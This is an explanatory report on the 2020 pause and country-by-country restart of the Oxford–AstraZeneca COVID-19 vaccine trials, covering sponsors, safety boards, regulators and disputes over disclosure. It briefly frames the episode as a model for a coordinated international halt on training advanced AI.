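# The 2020 pause of the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine trials, its country-by-country lifting, and the lessons for a shared halt on AI training

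## The vaccine, its trials and who could stop them

The Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine was among the first COVID-19 vaccines to reach large trials in people. Researchers at the University of Oxford designed it in early 2020, and AstraZeneca, a British-Swedish drug company, joined them to manufacture it and test it more widely. On 6 September 2020, the partners paused dosing in all their trials because a participant in Britain had developed an unexplained neurological illness. Researchers resumed the trials in Britain after six days and in other countries over the following weeks. In the United States, the pause lasted 47 days, until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agreed with the other regulators that the trial could resume, according to the University of Oxford's *Global clinical trials of COVID-19 vaccine resume*.

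Some people who worry about advanced AI want governments to jointly halt the training of the most powerful models. Such a halt might cover many countries while leaving each free to end it at home, roughly as the pause of the vaccine trials did.

### How the vaccine works

The vaccine is called ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 at Oxford, AZD1222 at AstraZeneca and Covishield in India. It is made from a chimpanzee adenovirus, one of a family of viruses that often cause colds. Oxford's researchers altered the virus so that it can enter human cells but not multiply there, and added the gene for the spike protein, which the coronavirus uses to attach to cells. After an injection, some of the recipient's cells use the gene to make spike protein for a while, and the immune system treats the protein as foreign. The review *Next-Generation Adenoviral Vector-Based Vaccines for Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus-2*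 (2025) describes how vaccines of this type provoke both antibodies and a response from immune cells, which prepares the body to fight the real virus. The vaccine contains no coronavirus, so it cannot cause COVID-19.

### Seven trials, three sponsors

Researchers usually test a vaccine in phases. Phase 1 looks for obvious harm in a small group, phase 2 measures the immune response in more people, and phase 3 compares thousands of vaccinated people with thousands who received something else, to see whether the vaccine prevents disease. During the pandemic, developers combined phases, which is why some trials had labels such as "phase 2/3". Each trial has a sponsor, the organisation legally responsible for it. The sponsor need not be the vaccine's inventor, manufacturer or main funder, and for this vaccine it differed from country to country.

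| Trial | Country | Sponsor | Phase | Start | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COV001 | Britain | University of Oxford | 1/2 | 23 April 2020 | 1,077 |
| COV002 | Britain | University of Oxford | 2/3 | 28 May 2020 | 10,673 |
| COV003 | Brazil | University of Oxford | 3 | 23 June 2020 | 10,002 |
| COV005 | South Africa | University of Oxford | 1/2 | 28 June 2020 | 2,096 |
| Serum Institute trial | India | Serum Institute of India | 2/3 | 25 August 2020 | 1,601 |
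| Japanese trial | Japan | AstraZeneca | 1/2 | Before 6 September 2020 | 256 |
| US trial | United States, with some sites in Chile and Peru | AstraZeneca | 3 | 28 August 2020 | 30,000 planned, 32,451 in the end |

The figures for the four Oxford trials are enrolments up to 4 November 2020, from *Safety and efficacy of the ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 vaccine (AZD1222) against SARS-CoV-2* (Voysey, Clemens and colleagues, 2021). Enrolment was lower on 6 September. It was lowest relative to the planned total in the United States, where it had begun only nine days earlier (Falsey, Sobieszczyk and Hirsch, 2021, *Phase 3 Safety and Efficacy of AZD1222 (ChAdOx1 nCoV-19) Covid-19 Vaccine*). Oxford expected the US trial to supply 30,000 of about 50,000 phase 3 volunteers worldwide. The FDA therefore had authority over most of the planned phase 3 testing, but very little of the testing done so far.

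Oxford sponsored the trials in Brazil and South Africa as well as in the UK. The Brazilian protocol, *A Randomized, Controlled, Phase III Study to Determine the Safety, Efficacy* (University of Oxford, 2020), names the university as sponsor and lists AstraZeneca's Brazilian arm as one of several funders, most of them Brazilian foundations. Shabir Madhi of the University of the Witwatersrand was the national principal investigator in South Africa, where Oxford was also the sponsor (University of Oxford, 2020).

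The Indian trial tested a version of the vaccine made by the Serum Institute of India, a manufacturer in Pune, using technology transferred from AstraZeneca. The Serum Institute ran the trial at 14 hospitals to check that its version produced as strong an immune response as the original and caused no serious harm (*A phase 2/3, participant-blind, observer-blind, randomised, controlled study to assess the safety*, 2021). The company paid for laboratories and trial management, and the Indian Council of Medical Research, a government body, paid the hospital sites' costs. *Strategy for COVID-19 vaccination in India* lists the Serum Institute as primary sponsor, so it was legally responsible for the trial, rather than Oxford or AstraZeneca.

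AstraZeneca sponsored the remaining two trials. The Japanese trial was small, and three people received the vaccine for each one who received a placebo (Asano, Okada and colleagues, 2021, *Immunogenicity and safety of AZD1222 (ChAdOx1 nCoV-19) against SARS-CoV-2 in Japan*). According to the Reagan-Udall Foundation, AstraZeneca led the American trial, and the US government paid for it through the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases.

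When dosing stopped in early September, an unusual number of volunteers in the Oxford trials had received one injection and were expecting another. Oxford had planned most of the trials around a single dose and added a second in July, after early volunteers showed strong immune responses to a booster. Second injections in COV002 began on 3 August. Among COV002 volunteers who received two standard doses, the median gap between injections was 69 days, and younger adults waited longer than older ones.

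### What happens when a participant falls ill

In a trial of 10,000 people, some will have strokes, car accidents and cancer diagnoses whatever the researchers inject. Trial rules therefore count any death, hospital stay, disability or similar harm during a trial as a serious adverse event, whether or not the treatment caused it. Most such events are unrelated to the product. The AstraZeneca trials were paused over a suspected case of transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord that can cause weakness, numbness or paralysis. The condition is rare, and infections and autoimmune diseases can bring it on, so it is hard to tell from a single case whether the vaccine was responsible.

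The site investigator, the doctor in charge of the trial at the clinic or hospital where the participant enrolled, makes the first judgement. Volunteers in the Oxford trials could phone a study physician at any hour. When one of them reported a serious illness, the site investigator recorded it and decided whether the injection might have caused it. If the investigator judges a serious illness "possibly related" to the vaccine and it is not already an expected side effect, it is classed as a suspected unexpected serious adverse reaction. Voysey and colleagues report that each suspected case of transverse myelitis classed this way triggered a study pause for review.

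The investigator often makes this judgment without knowing which injection the participant received. Participants in all the Oxford trials were masked, meaning that they did not know whether they had received the vaccine or a control. In Britain the control was a meningitis vaccine, chosen over salt water because it also makes the arm sore, which makes it harder for participants to guess their group. In South Africa the trial staff were masked too, except for the pharmacist who prepared the doses. Unmasking a participant, which means disclosing their group, rules out the new vaccine as the cause if they received the control. But it also weakens the trial's comparison between the groups, so researchers limit it. Under the South African protocol from the University of Oxford (2020), the trial team would tell the treating doctor the participant's group only if it was relevant and likely to change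 the patient's care. One South African volunteer had a fever above 40°C two days after an injection, and researchers counted it as potentially related to the vaccine. They did not unmask the volunteer, who recovered quickly and later took the second dose.

More serious cases go to a safety monitoring board, a group of independent experts who review a trial's safety data and advise whether it should continue. Unlike the investigators, its members can see all the adverse events so far, grouped by whether participants received the vaccine or the control.

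### Which board watched which trial

Voysey and colleagues report that one independent board covered all four Oxford trials and regularly reviewed safety data from Britain, Brazil and South Africa together. Its review of data from one country could determine what happened in another. For example, Brazilians over 55 could join COV003 only after the board had reviewed safety data on the same age group in the British trial, according to the registry entry in Veeva's *A Study of a Candidate COVID-19 Vaccine (COV003)*.

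The American trial had a different board. In June 2020 the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases appointed a single board for the COVID-19 vaccine trials that the US government was funding. *Data and Safety Monitoring of COVID-19 Vaccine Clinical Trials*, by Joffe, Babiker and other board members and staff, reports that the board had eleven members, from the United States, Brazil, South Africa and Britain, and a quorum of seven. It monitored the trials of the Moderna, Janssen and Novavax vaccines as well as AstraZeneca's, so that the same people would notice if a similar illness turned up in several trials.

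A typical board meeting began with the members alone. Company and government representatives, who did not know who had received the vaccine, then joined to present overall progress and any worrying illnesses. After they left, independent statisticians showed the board the results by group. When a serious case needed its own evaluation, the board learned which injection the patient had received. It could recommend a pause and, later, a restart.

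Formally, the board could only make recommendations. These went to a three-person oversight group for each trial, with one member from each of the two funding agencies and one from the company. When a vaccine recipient in Janssen's trial developed a rare type of blood clot and the trial paused, the board examined the case and endorsed the decision to resume. The board's members had to amend their charter before the chair could discuss safety with the FDA, and even then the chair needed the company's permission.

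The Indian trial had a separate Indian board, so at least three groups of experts had a claim to judge whether one illness in Britain made the vaccine too risky to keep testing. The Oxford board could compare thousands of vaccinated people with thousands of controls, while the American and Indian boards were overseeing trials less than two weeks old and relied on others for most of what they knew about the British case.

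### A pause and a hold

In a voluntary pause, the sponsor decides to stop dosing without an order from any authority. Other trial work can continue. During the 2020 pause, the University of Oxford kept up all routine follow-up appointments, so researchers continued to collect information on people who had already received an injection. Mahase's *Covid-19*, a report for the *BMJ*, described the pause as voluntary and also quoted AstraZeneca calling it "a routine action which has to happen". These descriptions can both be right, because a sponsor may have committed itself in advance to stop and investigate when certain illnesses appear, even though no regulator has told it to.

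A regulator can also stop a trial by order. In the United States this order is called a clinical hold, and the trial may not start or continue until the FDA agrees. Injections stop under either a sponsor's pause or a regulator's order, but the sponsor can end only its own pause, with whatever approval national rules require. If the regulator has ordered the stop, the sponsor can only send in data, answer questions and wait for a decision. A regulator can also issue an order during a sponsor's pause, and the trial then cannot restart until the regulator agrees.

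Even where the sponsors alone had decided to pause, they did not treat the decision to resume as theirs alone. According to the Reagan-Udall Foundation's summary, an independent committee in Britain finished its investigation and advised the national regulator that the trials could safely resume, and dosing restarted after the regulator confirmed this. Sponsors had good reason to wait, because the agency that decides whether a trial may continue will usually decide later whether the company may sell the product.

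AstraZeneca never restarted one phase 3 trial of the vaccine, which it had put on hold in September 2020 because of a safety concern in a different trial. According to the registry entry, *AZD1222 Vaccine for the Prevention of COVID-19*, the company decided not to restart it because by then it had a similar study with a different design and preferred to complete that one.

### Authority stops at the border

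Each regulator had power only over the trials on its own territory. The regulators were the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) in Britain, Anvisa in Brazil, the South African Health Products Regulatory Authority in South Africa, the Drugs Controller General in India, the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency in Japan and the FDA in the United States. Ethics committees, which protect participants' interests and must approve a trial before it begins, were more local still. *Serum levels of anti-PF4 IgG after AZD1222 (ChAdOx1 nCoV-19) vaccination* records that the US trial needed approval from one committee for its three Chilean centres, from another for three centres in Peru and from several more within the United States.

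A mix-up over doses earlier in 2020 shows how each country's regulator decided separately. Two methods of measuring the amount of virus in a batch gave different results, and some British volunteers received about half the intended first dose. Oxford took the problem to the MHRA, which reviewed and approved the correction. When variable measurements led to half doses for 44 people in South Africa, the researchers had to get the South African regulator's approval for the adjustment too, though the vaccine and the sponsor were the same.

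Regulators could influence trials outside their authority. Oxford wrote its plan for analysing the combined results with extensive comments from the European Medicines Agency, although none of the four trials took place in the European Union. AstraZeneca's *Clinical Study Protocol* (2020) records that the company revised the US protocol on 17 September 2020, during the pause, mainly to answer comments from the FDA. It also records statistical changes made at the request of the safety monitoring board. Sponsors listen to regulators who may later license their product. But the European agency could not stop the trial in Brazil, and the MHRA's agreement to a restart could not authorise one in the United States.

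Each sponsor could stop only its own trials. Oxford could decide on its own to stop dosing in Britain, Brazil and South Africa, and AstraZeneca could do the same in the United States and Japan. Neither sponsored the trial in India, where injections would stop only if the Serum Institute chose to stop them or the Indian regulator ordered it to.

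## Two illnesses and an incomplete worldwide pause, July to 11 September 2020

### The July illness

Oxford had already paused COV002, its large British trial, once that summer, though few people outside the trial knew. A volunteer had developed symptoms that looked like transverse myelitis, and a notice to participants dated 12 July described the illness. The volunteer had received one dose of the vaccine, according to a September 2020 New York Times article excerpted by Hot Air (2020). Dosing stopped for "several days", Medical Xpress (2020) reported, and resumed after independent experts had reviewed the case. AstraZeneca later said that the volunteer had previously undiagnosed multiple sclerosis, a chronic disease of the nervous system, and that it was unrelated to the vaccine.

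Oxford told other volunteers about the pause, but neither it nor AstraZeneca announced it to the public at the time. Oxford's *Participant Information Sheet* (2020), dated 30 July and written for the smaller COV001 trial, said that one volunteer had developed neurological symptoms, that the study had paused for a safety review, and that doctors had then diagnosed an unrelated neurological illness.

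The main account of what American regulators knew is The New York Times' *AstraZeneca Missteps Undermined U.S. Faith in Coronavirus Vaccine*, published in December 2020. Its account of the FDA's side comes from unnamed people with knowledge of the agency's talks with the company, and an FDA spokeswoman declined to comment. Michele Meixell, an AstraZeneca spokeswoman, told the newspaper that the company had informed the FDA of the July illness on 15 July. The unnamed people said that at least some of the agency's top officials never heard about it. Both statements could be true if the message reached someone at the FDA but was not passed on to those officials. The American trial was still six weeks from starting, so the agency had no volunteers in it to protect yet.

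### The second illness and the pause of 6 September

The second patient was a 37-year-old woman in Britain who had been healthy before the trial. She received her first dose of the vaccine in early June and her second in late August. On 2 September she tripped while running and was jolted, but did not fall. The next day she had trouble walking and using her hands, pain and weakness in her arms, reduced feeling in her torso, and a headache. She went into hospital on 5 September.

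These details come from an internal AstraZeneca safety report that CNN obtained later that month. CNN's article, which SouthGATV republished as *Internal AstraZeneca safety report sheds light on neurological condition*, adds that researchers were worried enough to file the case as a suspected unexpected serious adverse reaction. Tripping could also have caused the woman's symptoms, since a neck injury can damage the spinal cord, but the report recorded no obvious neck injury. A neurologist who saw her thought the symptoms were consistent with transverse myelitis and noted that they were improving quickly.

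Neurologists quoted in KFF Health News' *NIH 'Very Concerned' About Serious Side Effect in Coronavirus Vaccine Trial* put the rate of illnesses like transverse myelitis at perhaps one in 250,000 people. By mid-September, Oxford's researchers had given the vaccine to a little over 5,000 people. At that rate, the chance of a coincidental case among them was about 2%, and probably lower, because most had received the vaccine only weeks or months before. Coincidence therefore looks unlikely, but less unlikely than that figure suggests, because doctors would have reacted the same way to any of dozens of rare and frightening illnesses. The chance of at least one such illness occurring in a large trial is much higher than the chance of any particular one.

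William Schaffner, an infectious disease specialist at Vanderbilt University, told KFF Health News that a second case of transverse myelitis would shut the trial down. The July diagnosis therefore mattered, because the September case would have been the second if the July volunteer had had transverse myelitis rather than multiple sclerosis.

On Sunday 6 September, three days after the woman's symptoms began, the partners stopped injections. Outsiders could not tell at first whether a regulator had forced them to. AstraZeneca told the health news site STAT that it had initiated the stop itself, according to the copy of STAT's story in ChemDiv's *AstraZeneca Covid-19 vaccine study put on hold due to suspected adverse reaction*. In a statement on 9 September, AstraZeneca (2020) called it a "voluntary pause of vaccination across all trials". The later announcement of the British restart, preserved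 in Cambridge Science Park's *COVID-19 vaccine AZD1222 clinical trials resumed in the UK* (2020), described a pause across "all global trials". Both descriptions were wrong about India, where the Serum Institute had not stopped.

### 8 September: a phone call and a news story

The partners made no public announcement for two days. Monday was Labor Day, a US public holiday. On Tuesday, the chief executives of nine vaccine developers, including AstraZeneca's Pascal Soriot, signed a pledge to seek approval only for vaccines that large phase 3 trials had shown to be safe and effective (Ren, 2020, *AstraZeneca & Oxford University Suspend COVID-19 Vaccine Trial*).

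That afternoon, AstraZeneca officials held a conference call with the FDA about what the company had to do to get its vaccine approved. They did not mention that the company had stopped its trials worldwide, including the one in the United States, two days earlier. The New York Times opened its December article by reporting this omission, and KFF Health News' *New Results Confirm AstraZeneca's Half-Dose 'Mistake' Is 90% Effective* (2020), a digest of that day's coverage, reproduces the passage.

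STAT published the news a few hours after the call, and Political Wire's *Vaccine Trials Halted In United Kingdom* (2020) quoted the story at 5:53 pm US Eastern time. According to the New York Times' unnamed sources, key FDA officials found out from STAT's story, and one source described the agency's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, as stunned. The US government had pledged more than $1 billion to AstraZeneca and expected 300 million doses in return if the vaccine worked.

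The first reports gave few details. Axios' *AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine trial paused* (2020) listed what the public did not yet know: what the reaction was, when it had happened, how severe or rare it might be, who had paused the study and for how long. Ren and several other journalists wrote that AstraZeneca had suspended the trials on the Tuesday, but the pause had begun two days earlier.

*COVID-19 vaccine still on track for later this year despite trial pause* (Kahn, 2020) reports that Soriot said on 10 September that Oxford and AstraZeneca had informed the regulators in each country with a trial as soon as the pause began. This is hard to reconcile with the New York Times' account, unless a written notice went to the FDA but did not reach the people on the call, which is roughly what the newspaper's sources described for July. The company's account has the advantage of being on the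 record. But neither Soriot's general assurance, made while he was under criticism, nor the company's later statement to the newspaper that it shared all data with regulators "in a timely manner" gives the date of any message to the FDA.

The omission probably did not endanger anyone in the American trial, since injections there had stopped on 6 September. But because of it, the FDA lost two days in which it could have asked questions or looked for similar symptoms among the few Americans already injected. It also gave officials reason to wonder what else the company might leave out, just as they were about to depend on it for details of a case in another country.

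### What Soriot told investors

On Wednesday 9 September AstraZeneca's public statement referred only to "a single event of an unexplained illness" in the British trial. The same day, Soriot told investors on a private J.P. Morgan conference call that the patient was a woman with symptoms consistent with transverse myelitis. He said she was recovering and would probably leave hospital that day. Ren reported that she had received the vaccine, not the control. Soriot also disclosed the July pause.

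The public learned this from some of the investors. STAT based its story on three people who had taken part, according to GMA Network's *AstraZeneca CEO*. AstraZeneca disputed part of the coverage. A spokesperson told reporters that Soriot had not confirmed a case of transverse myelitis, that there was no final diagnosis, and that an independent committee would establish one after more tests. FDAnews' *AstraZeneca Says Cause of 'Unexplained Illness' in Phase 3 Vaccine Trial* reported that the company did confirm the "brief trial pause in July". On Thursday another spokesman, Matthew Kent, repeated that the company did not know whether the illness was transverse myelitis.

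Yet the internal safety report, dated that same Thursday, twice describes the woman's transverse myelitis as "confirmed". A contractor used the same word on the cover sheet when sending the report to doctors at the trial sites on 11 September. After CNN published the contents, AstraZeneca replied that the diagnosis was inaccurate and based on preliminary findings, according to Bloomberg's *AstraZeneca Denies Vaccine Trial Subject Had Nerve Ailment*. That defence has some support, since the document was labelled "initial report" and the neurologist it cited had used the more cautious phrase "consistent with". Still, the company told doctors that a diagnosis was confirmed in the same week that it told the public there was none.

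### Privacy, masking and the case for saying more

Ed Silverman, a columnist at STAT, complained in Democracy Now!'s *What Went Wrong with AstraZeneca's Vaccine Trial* (2020) that Soriot had acted as if this were business as usual, giving the public a bland statement and investors the details. Silverman said that companies testing vaccines built on similar technology would also want the details, to learn whether their own volunteers were at risk, as would people deciding whether to join a trial.

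Avindra Nath, a clinical director at the US National Institutes of Health, made a similar complaint. He told KFF Health News that the institutes would like to help investigate but that "the lack of information makes it difficult to do so". Jesse Goodman, a former chief scientist of the FDA, said he respected patient confidentiality but asked for the diagnosis or, if there was no clear one, the reviewers' reasons for letting the British trial restart. Peter Hotez of Baylor College of Medicine told CNN that the company's conduct was "just not acceptable". Hotez was developing a vaccine of his own, which may have influenced his view.

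Not everyone agreed. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccine development, praised AstraZeneca and Oxford on 9 September for their transparency and speed, according to CIDRAP's *AstraZeneca pauses COVID vaccine trial as pandemic deaths near 900,000*. The coalition was helping to pay for the vaccine, so it was not a neutral judge. But Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health, told a Senate panel the same day that stopping over a single serious illness was not at all unprecedented in a trial with tens of thousands of participants. Announcing every such stop might lead people to see ordinary caution as evidence of danger.

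Soriot defended himself partly by appealing to custom. Kahn quoted him as saying on 10 September that "You don't make big announcements in the press" and that a company running a trial informs the regulators. Two weeks later he gave more specific reasons, reported in *Under fire, AstraZeneca CEO defends transparency of COVID-19 vaccine trials* (Kahn, 2020). He said further details might reveal the volunteer's identity. They might also unmask the study by letting the doctors running it work out which groups were receiving the vaccine, which would spoil the results.

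Privacy was a good reason to withhold some details. Only one volunteer was in hospital with this illness, and her age, the dates of her injections and the story of her run would have identified her to anyone who knew her. But the company withheld more than her privacy required. Oxford could have published the date of the pause and the reviewers' reasoning without revealing who she was.

The masking argument looks weaker. Disclosing that one sick volunteer received the vaccine unmasks her, but it is difficult to see how it would tell doctors what the thousands of others had received. Soriot had also already told investors, on a call with a bank's clients, which injection she had been given. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that disclosing it could damage the trial.

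The sponsors divided responsibility, which made it harder to get an answer. When CNN asked AstraZeneca about the woman, the company pointed to an information sheet on Oxford's website. Oxford declined to discuss her, citing confidentiality. Moncef Slaoui, an adviser to the American government's vaccine programme, referred questions about participants and pauses to the sponsors.

In the 15 September version of the *Participant Information Sheet* (2020) for COV002, Oxford told volunteers that some participants had developed "unexplained neurological symptoms", and that reviewers had judged the illnesses either unlikely to be linked to the vaccine or impossible to classify on the evidence. Oxford did not say which judgement applied to which illness. The July notice had named transverse myelitis, so volunteers were told less about the second case than about the first.

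### India stops four days late

The Indian trial was still running on 9 September. "It is continuing and we have faced no issues at all", the Serum Institute said that day, according to Firstpost's *Coronavirus vaccine tracker* (2020). Its chief executive, Adar Poonawalla, also told Business Today that the trial had not stopped.

AstraZeneca and Oxford could ask the Serum Institute to pause its Indian trial, but the institute was the trial's sponsor and did not have to agree. On 2 August the Indian regulator had given it permission to run the trial, and the partners' decision to stop their own trials did not change that permission or legally require the institute to stop injecting people.

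The absence of problems in India was poor evidence that the vaccine was safe, because the trial was small and only about two weeks old. If the vaccine caused transverse myelitis in one of every 10,000 people, an alarming rate, there would still have been about an 85% chance of no cases among the 1,600 volunteers, even if all of them had already received it. For a danger this rare, the Serum Institute had to rely on information from the larger trials abroad, and the researchers running those trials had just paused them.

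The same day, V. G. Somani, the Drugs Controller General, sent the Serum Institute a show-cause notice, a formal demand that a company explain why the authority should not act against it. He complained that the company had not told him AstraZeneca had paused the trials in other countries, and had not submitted an analysis of the serious adverse event to justify continuing in India. Citing rule 30 of India's 2019 clinical trial rules, he asked why he should not suspend its permission to run the trial until it had established that patients were safe. He wanted an immediate reply and warned that without one he would assume the company had no explanation.

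The Serum Institute replied that it was following the regulator's direction and "so far were not told to pause the trials", Rediff (2020) reported. It said it would follow Somani's instructions if he had safety concerns. The company had treated the lack of an order as permission to continue, while Somani expected it to give him the news and its own assessment of the risk. Firstpost reported that he acted after press reports of the pause. He complained about what the Serum Institute had failed to tell him, which does not show whether Oxford or AstraZeneca had contacted his office, as Soriot's claim about informing every regulator would imply.

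The Serum Institute probably could not have done everything he demanded. The patient was in Britain, in a trial that Oxford sponsored, and AstraZeneca did not send its initial safety report to trial doctors until 11 September. The Serum Institute could have stopped at once on the news alone, but it could hardly have produced a serious analysis of whether the vaccine had caused the illness.

On Thursday 10 September the company gave way and announced that it was "pausing India trials till AstraZeneca restarts the trials", in a statement that Firstpost published. By then, Indian volunteers had spent four days in a trial of a vaccine that its developers had stopped giving to anyone else. There was also pressure to continue the trial, as Business Today noted that India had just recorded 95,735 new infections and 1,172 deaths in one day, its highest daily totals until then.

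The Serum Institute did not say which country's trial had to restart before it would resume its own. Taken literally, its promise tied an Indian trial to a foreign company's decision, with no mention of any Indian review.

Somani replaced this with his own terms on Friday 11 September. He ordered the Serum Institute to stop recruiting until further notice, monitor the people it had already vaccinated more closely, and report to him on that monitoring. Before recruiting again, it would need clearance from the safety monitoring boards in both Britain and India, and then from his office, according to ThePrint. The Wire Science reported that Somani later let recruitment resume under further conditions.

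## Britain, Brazil, South Africa, India and Japan restart, 12 September to 2 October 2020

The British board whose clearance Somani wanted had already recommended a restart when he issued his order to the Serum Institute on 11 September. Britain resumed injections the next day without waiting for any other country to agree. Brazil, South Africa and India followed within three days, and Japan in early October.

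| Country | Injections stopped | Who cleared the restart | Restart | Days halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 6 September | MHRA | 12 September | 6 |
| Brazil | 6 September | Anvisa and Conep, the national research ethics body | 14 September | 8 |
| South Africa | 6 September | South African Health Products Regulatory Authority and university ethics committees | 15 September | 9 |
| India | 10 September | Drugs Controller General | 15 September (approval) | 5 |
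| Japan | 6 September | AstraZeneca, after discussion with the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency | 2 October | 26 |
| United States | 6 September | FDA | 23 October (approval) | 47 |

India had the shortest halt because the Serum Institute stopped late. The length given for India runs to the day the regulator approved the restart, and the first injection may have come later. The length given for the United States also runs to the approval, which the University of Oxford announced on 23 October.

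### Britain: two days of review

The safety monitoring board for Oxford's trials met on Thursday 10 September and recommended that injections resume once the MHRA had reviewed the data and the request to restart, and the ethics committee had considered the matter. According to an MHRA email later published by the UK COVID-19 Inquiry (2025), the agency had the request and all the available data by 11 September, and that afternoon it took advice from the Commission on Human Medicines, a panel of independent experts. The commission considered the woman's illness alongside the rest of the safety data and agreed with the board.

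Jonathan Van-Tam, one of England's deputy chief medical officers, received the email that day. He told the UK COVID-19 Inquiry that the board, the commission and the MHRA had agreed by then that the trials could resume. Oxford announced the restart on Saturday 12 September.

The MHRA had moved just as fast in July. Van-Tam heard on Monday 13 July that the trials had stopped the previous Friday, and an MHRA official told him the next day that the agency had approved the restart. In *Witness Statement of Professor Sir Andrew Pollard* (2024), Pollard, who led Oxford's trials, attributes this speed to MHRA staff following the programme so closely that they were already fully briefed whenever a decision came up. A reviewer who knows the vaccine, the protocol and the earlier illness can reasonably judge a new case in a day or two, which would probably be too little time for a reviewer starting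 from nothing.

Still, the reviewers decided before all the woman's test results were in. Minutes of an expert group of the Commission on Human Medicines (2020) show that Oxford's investigators were still following up some outstanding results on 14 October, a month after the restart. The minutes also record that adverse events were fairly evenly split between people given the COVID-19 vaccine and people given the meningitis vaccine. That is reassuring about common harms, but an illness that affects one person in several thousand would barely change the overall totals.

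In July, Van-Tam had written to the chief medical officer that the illness appeared to be "the same safety signal" as one seen with an Ebola vaccine built on Oxford's virus. An earlier case would have made coincidence harder to believe, but he was passing on rumours and called the details "opaque" in the same email. Oxford was in a much better position to know, and it told volunteers in its September *Participant Information Sheet* that researchers had not previously seen serious nervous-system reactions after similar vaccines based on the same virus.

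### What "insufficient evidence" permits

AstraZeneca announced that the MHRA had confirmed it was safe to resume the UK trial. The University of Oxford (2020) cited recommendations from the safety committee and the regulator. Neither organisation said in its statement whether the vaccine had made the woman ill. Scientific American's *Coronavirus Vaccine U.K. Trial Restarts, but Scientists Question Lack of Transparency* reported that scientists objected to the missing details.

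The public learned of the finding on causation through consent forms. Reuters obtained a draft of an updated form for trial participants and described it in an October story, carried by Metro Philadelphia as *AstraZeneca U.S. COVID-19 vaccine trial may resume as soon as this week*. According to the draft, British reviewers had found "insufficient evidence to say for certain" that the illness was or was not related to the vaccine, but recommended that vaccinations continue with close monitoring of the woman and the other participants. Oxford's information sheet of 15 September had used the same phrase without specifying the illness. The draft form concerned only the case behind the September pause, so that was the illness the reviewers could not classify.

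A reviewer could find "insufficient evidence" whether they put the chance that the vaccine was to blame at 5% or 60%, so that finding alone cannot explain the restart. The reviewers must also have decided that volunteers could reasonably take the risk while the cause remained unknown. The same finding would keep a trial closed under a rule that the vaccine must be cleared first, but would let it reopen under a rule that trials may run until someone finds good evidence of harm. The British bodies applied something close to the second rule, with extra monitoring.

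There is a good case for restarting without certainty about the cause. Doctors can seldom say for certain what caused a single case of a rare illness, so a rule that required certainty would end many large trials. A longer pause would not have helped much either once the woman's own tests were back, because researchers could narrow the estimate of the risk only by vaccinating more people. If the vaccine did cause her illness, one case among the roughly 5,000 people vaccinated by then is statistically compatible with a true risk between about one in 200,000 and one in 900. Vaccinating another 5,000 people without a second case would lower the upper end to about one in 1,800.

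Volunteers bear the risk of a restart while the researchers learn. "Insufficient evidence" also sets no upper limit on that risk and does not specify what further evidence would stop the trial again. Oxford partly addressed this through consent, promising in its information sheet to tell participants about relevant new information and to ask those who stayed in the trial to sign an updated form. But this protection depends on the quality of the information, and the sheet did not name the suspected diagnosis.

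The University of Oxford's *Oxford COVID-19 trial vaccinations resume in South Africa* gave a more confident account of the same review, reporting the board's conclusion that the illness was "unlikely to be related to the vaccination process". In *Witness Statement of Dr Justin Green* (2024), Green, of AstraZeneca, wrote that the board "did not conclude that there was likely to be any causal association", which is a weaker claim than that it found a link unlikely.

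The board may have thought a link unlikely while the MHRA thought there was too little evidence to judge. Reuters attributed the "insufficient evidence" finding to regulatory officials, but Oxford's information sheet attributes that phrase to independent reviewers, so the board may have shared the doubt. Either way, people in different countries received different accounts of one review. A South African reading Oxford's announcement would have thought the vaccine was probably not the cause. A British volunteer reading the sheet dated 15 September, the day South Africa restarted, would have learned that the reviewers could not tell whether the vaccine was linked to the illness in at least one case.

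### Brazil: from no official notice to approval in one day

Brazilian institutions learned of the British restart haphazardly. When Congresso em Foco, a Brazilian news site, asked AstraZeneca about it on 12 September, the company said it had no information. Fiocruz, the public health foundation that was to produce the vaccine in Brazil, had found out from a note by the Federal University of São Paulo, which coordinated the Brazilian trial. Brazil's regulator, Anvisa, had heard from Oxford but complained that the MHRA, which had authorised the restart, had not officially informed it. Anvisa expected AstraZeneca to apply for fresh permission "in the coming days".

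Anvisa's specialists met that afternoon to consider information from the MHRA, the trial's safety monitoring board and AstraZeneca, Congresso em Foco reported. After assessing the illness, its possible cause and the trial's wider safety data, they concluded that the benefits still outweighed the risks. Anvisa approved the restart by evening, promising to keep monitoring all adverse events in the trial and to act if a Brazilian volunteer became seriously ill. Conep agreed, and the two bodies told the Federal University of São Paulo that every centre could vaccinate from Monday 14 September, according to the University of Oxford's *Brazilian trial of Oxford vaccine resumes*. The centres had recruited 4,600 volunteers by then.

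Anvisa's decision was partly reliance, meaning one regulator's use of another's assessment in reaching its own decision. The Daily Maverick, a South African news site, reported that Anvisa had approved the restart after reviewing data from the MHRA. But Anvisa also considered for itself whether the vaccine had caused the illness, and gave its own reason for allowing the restart. Weighing benefit against risk is also a more candid basis for a restart than simply saying the vaccine is safe, because a regulator can find the balance favourable without knowing whether the vaccine caused the illness.

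The Brazilian review probably did not go deep, because Anvisa had still been seeking access to all the company's information earlier that day. In an afternoon, its specialists could check the British reasoning for gaps and ask whether anything about Brazil called for a different decision, but they could hardly have reinvestigated the woman's illness.

### South Africa: the shared board's advice

The South African trial had stopped because Oxford's board also oversaw it. During the pause, Shabir Madhi, who led the trial, said the decision to resume would follow that board's recommendation, Medical Brief reported. The national regulator and the ethics committees of the University of the Witwatersrand and the University of Cape Town then approved the restart, and vaccination resumed on 15 September.

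Daily Maverick's *South Africa resumes Oxford Covid-19 vaccine trial after reassurance on safety* (2020) dates the global pause to 9 September and describes the whole process as taking less than a week. Oxford, the trial's sponsor, dated the pause in all its trials to 6 September, which makes the halt nine days long. The 9 September date probably reflects when the news broke.

The University of the Witwatersrand (Wits) explained the restart by citing the board's view that the British illness was unlikely to be related to vaccination. It did not mention a separate South African finding on the cause, though the regulator may well have made one in private. On the public record, South Africa followed the board's view, and its own institutions decided whether that was good enough for South African volunteers. This differs slightly from reliance in the usual sense, because the advice came from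 the trial's own board and not from a foreign regulator.

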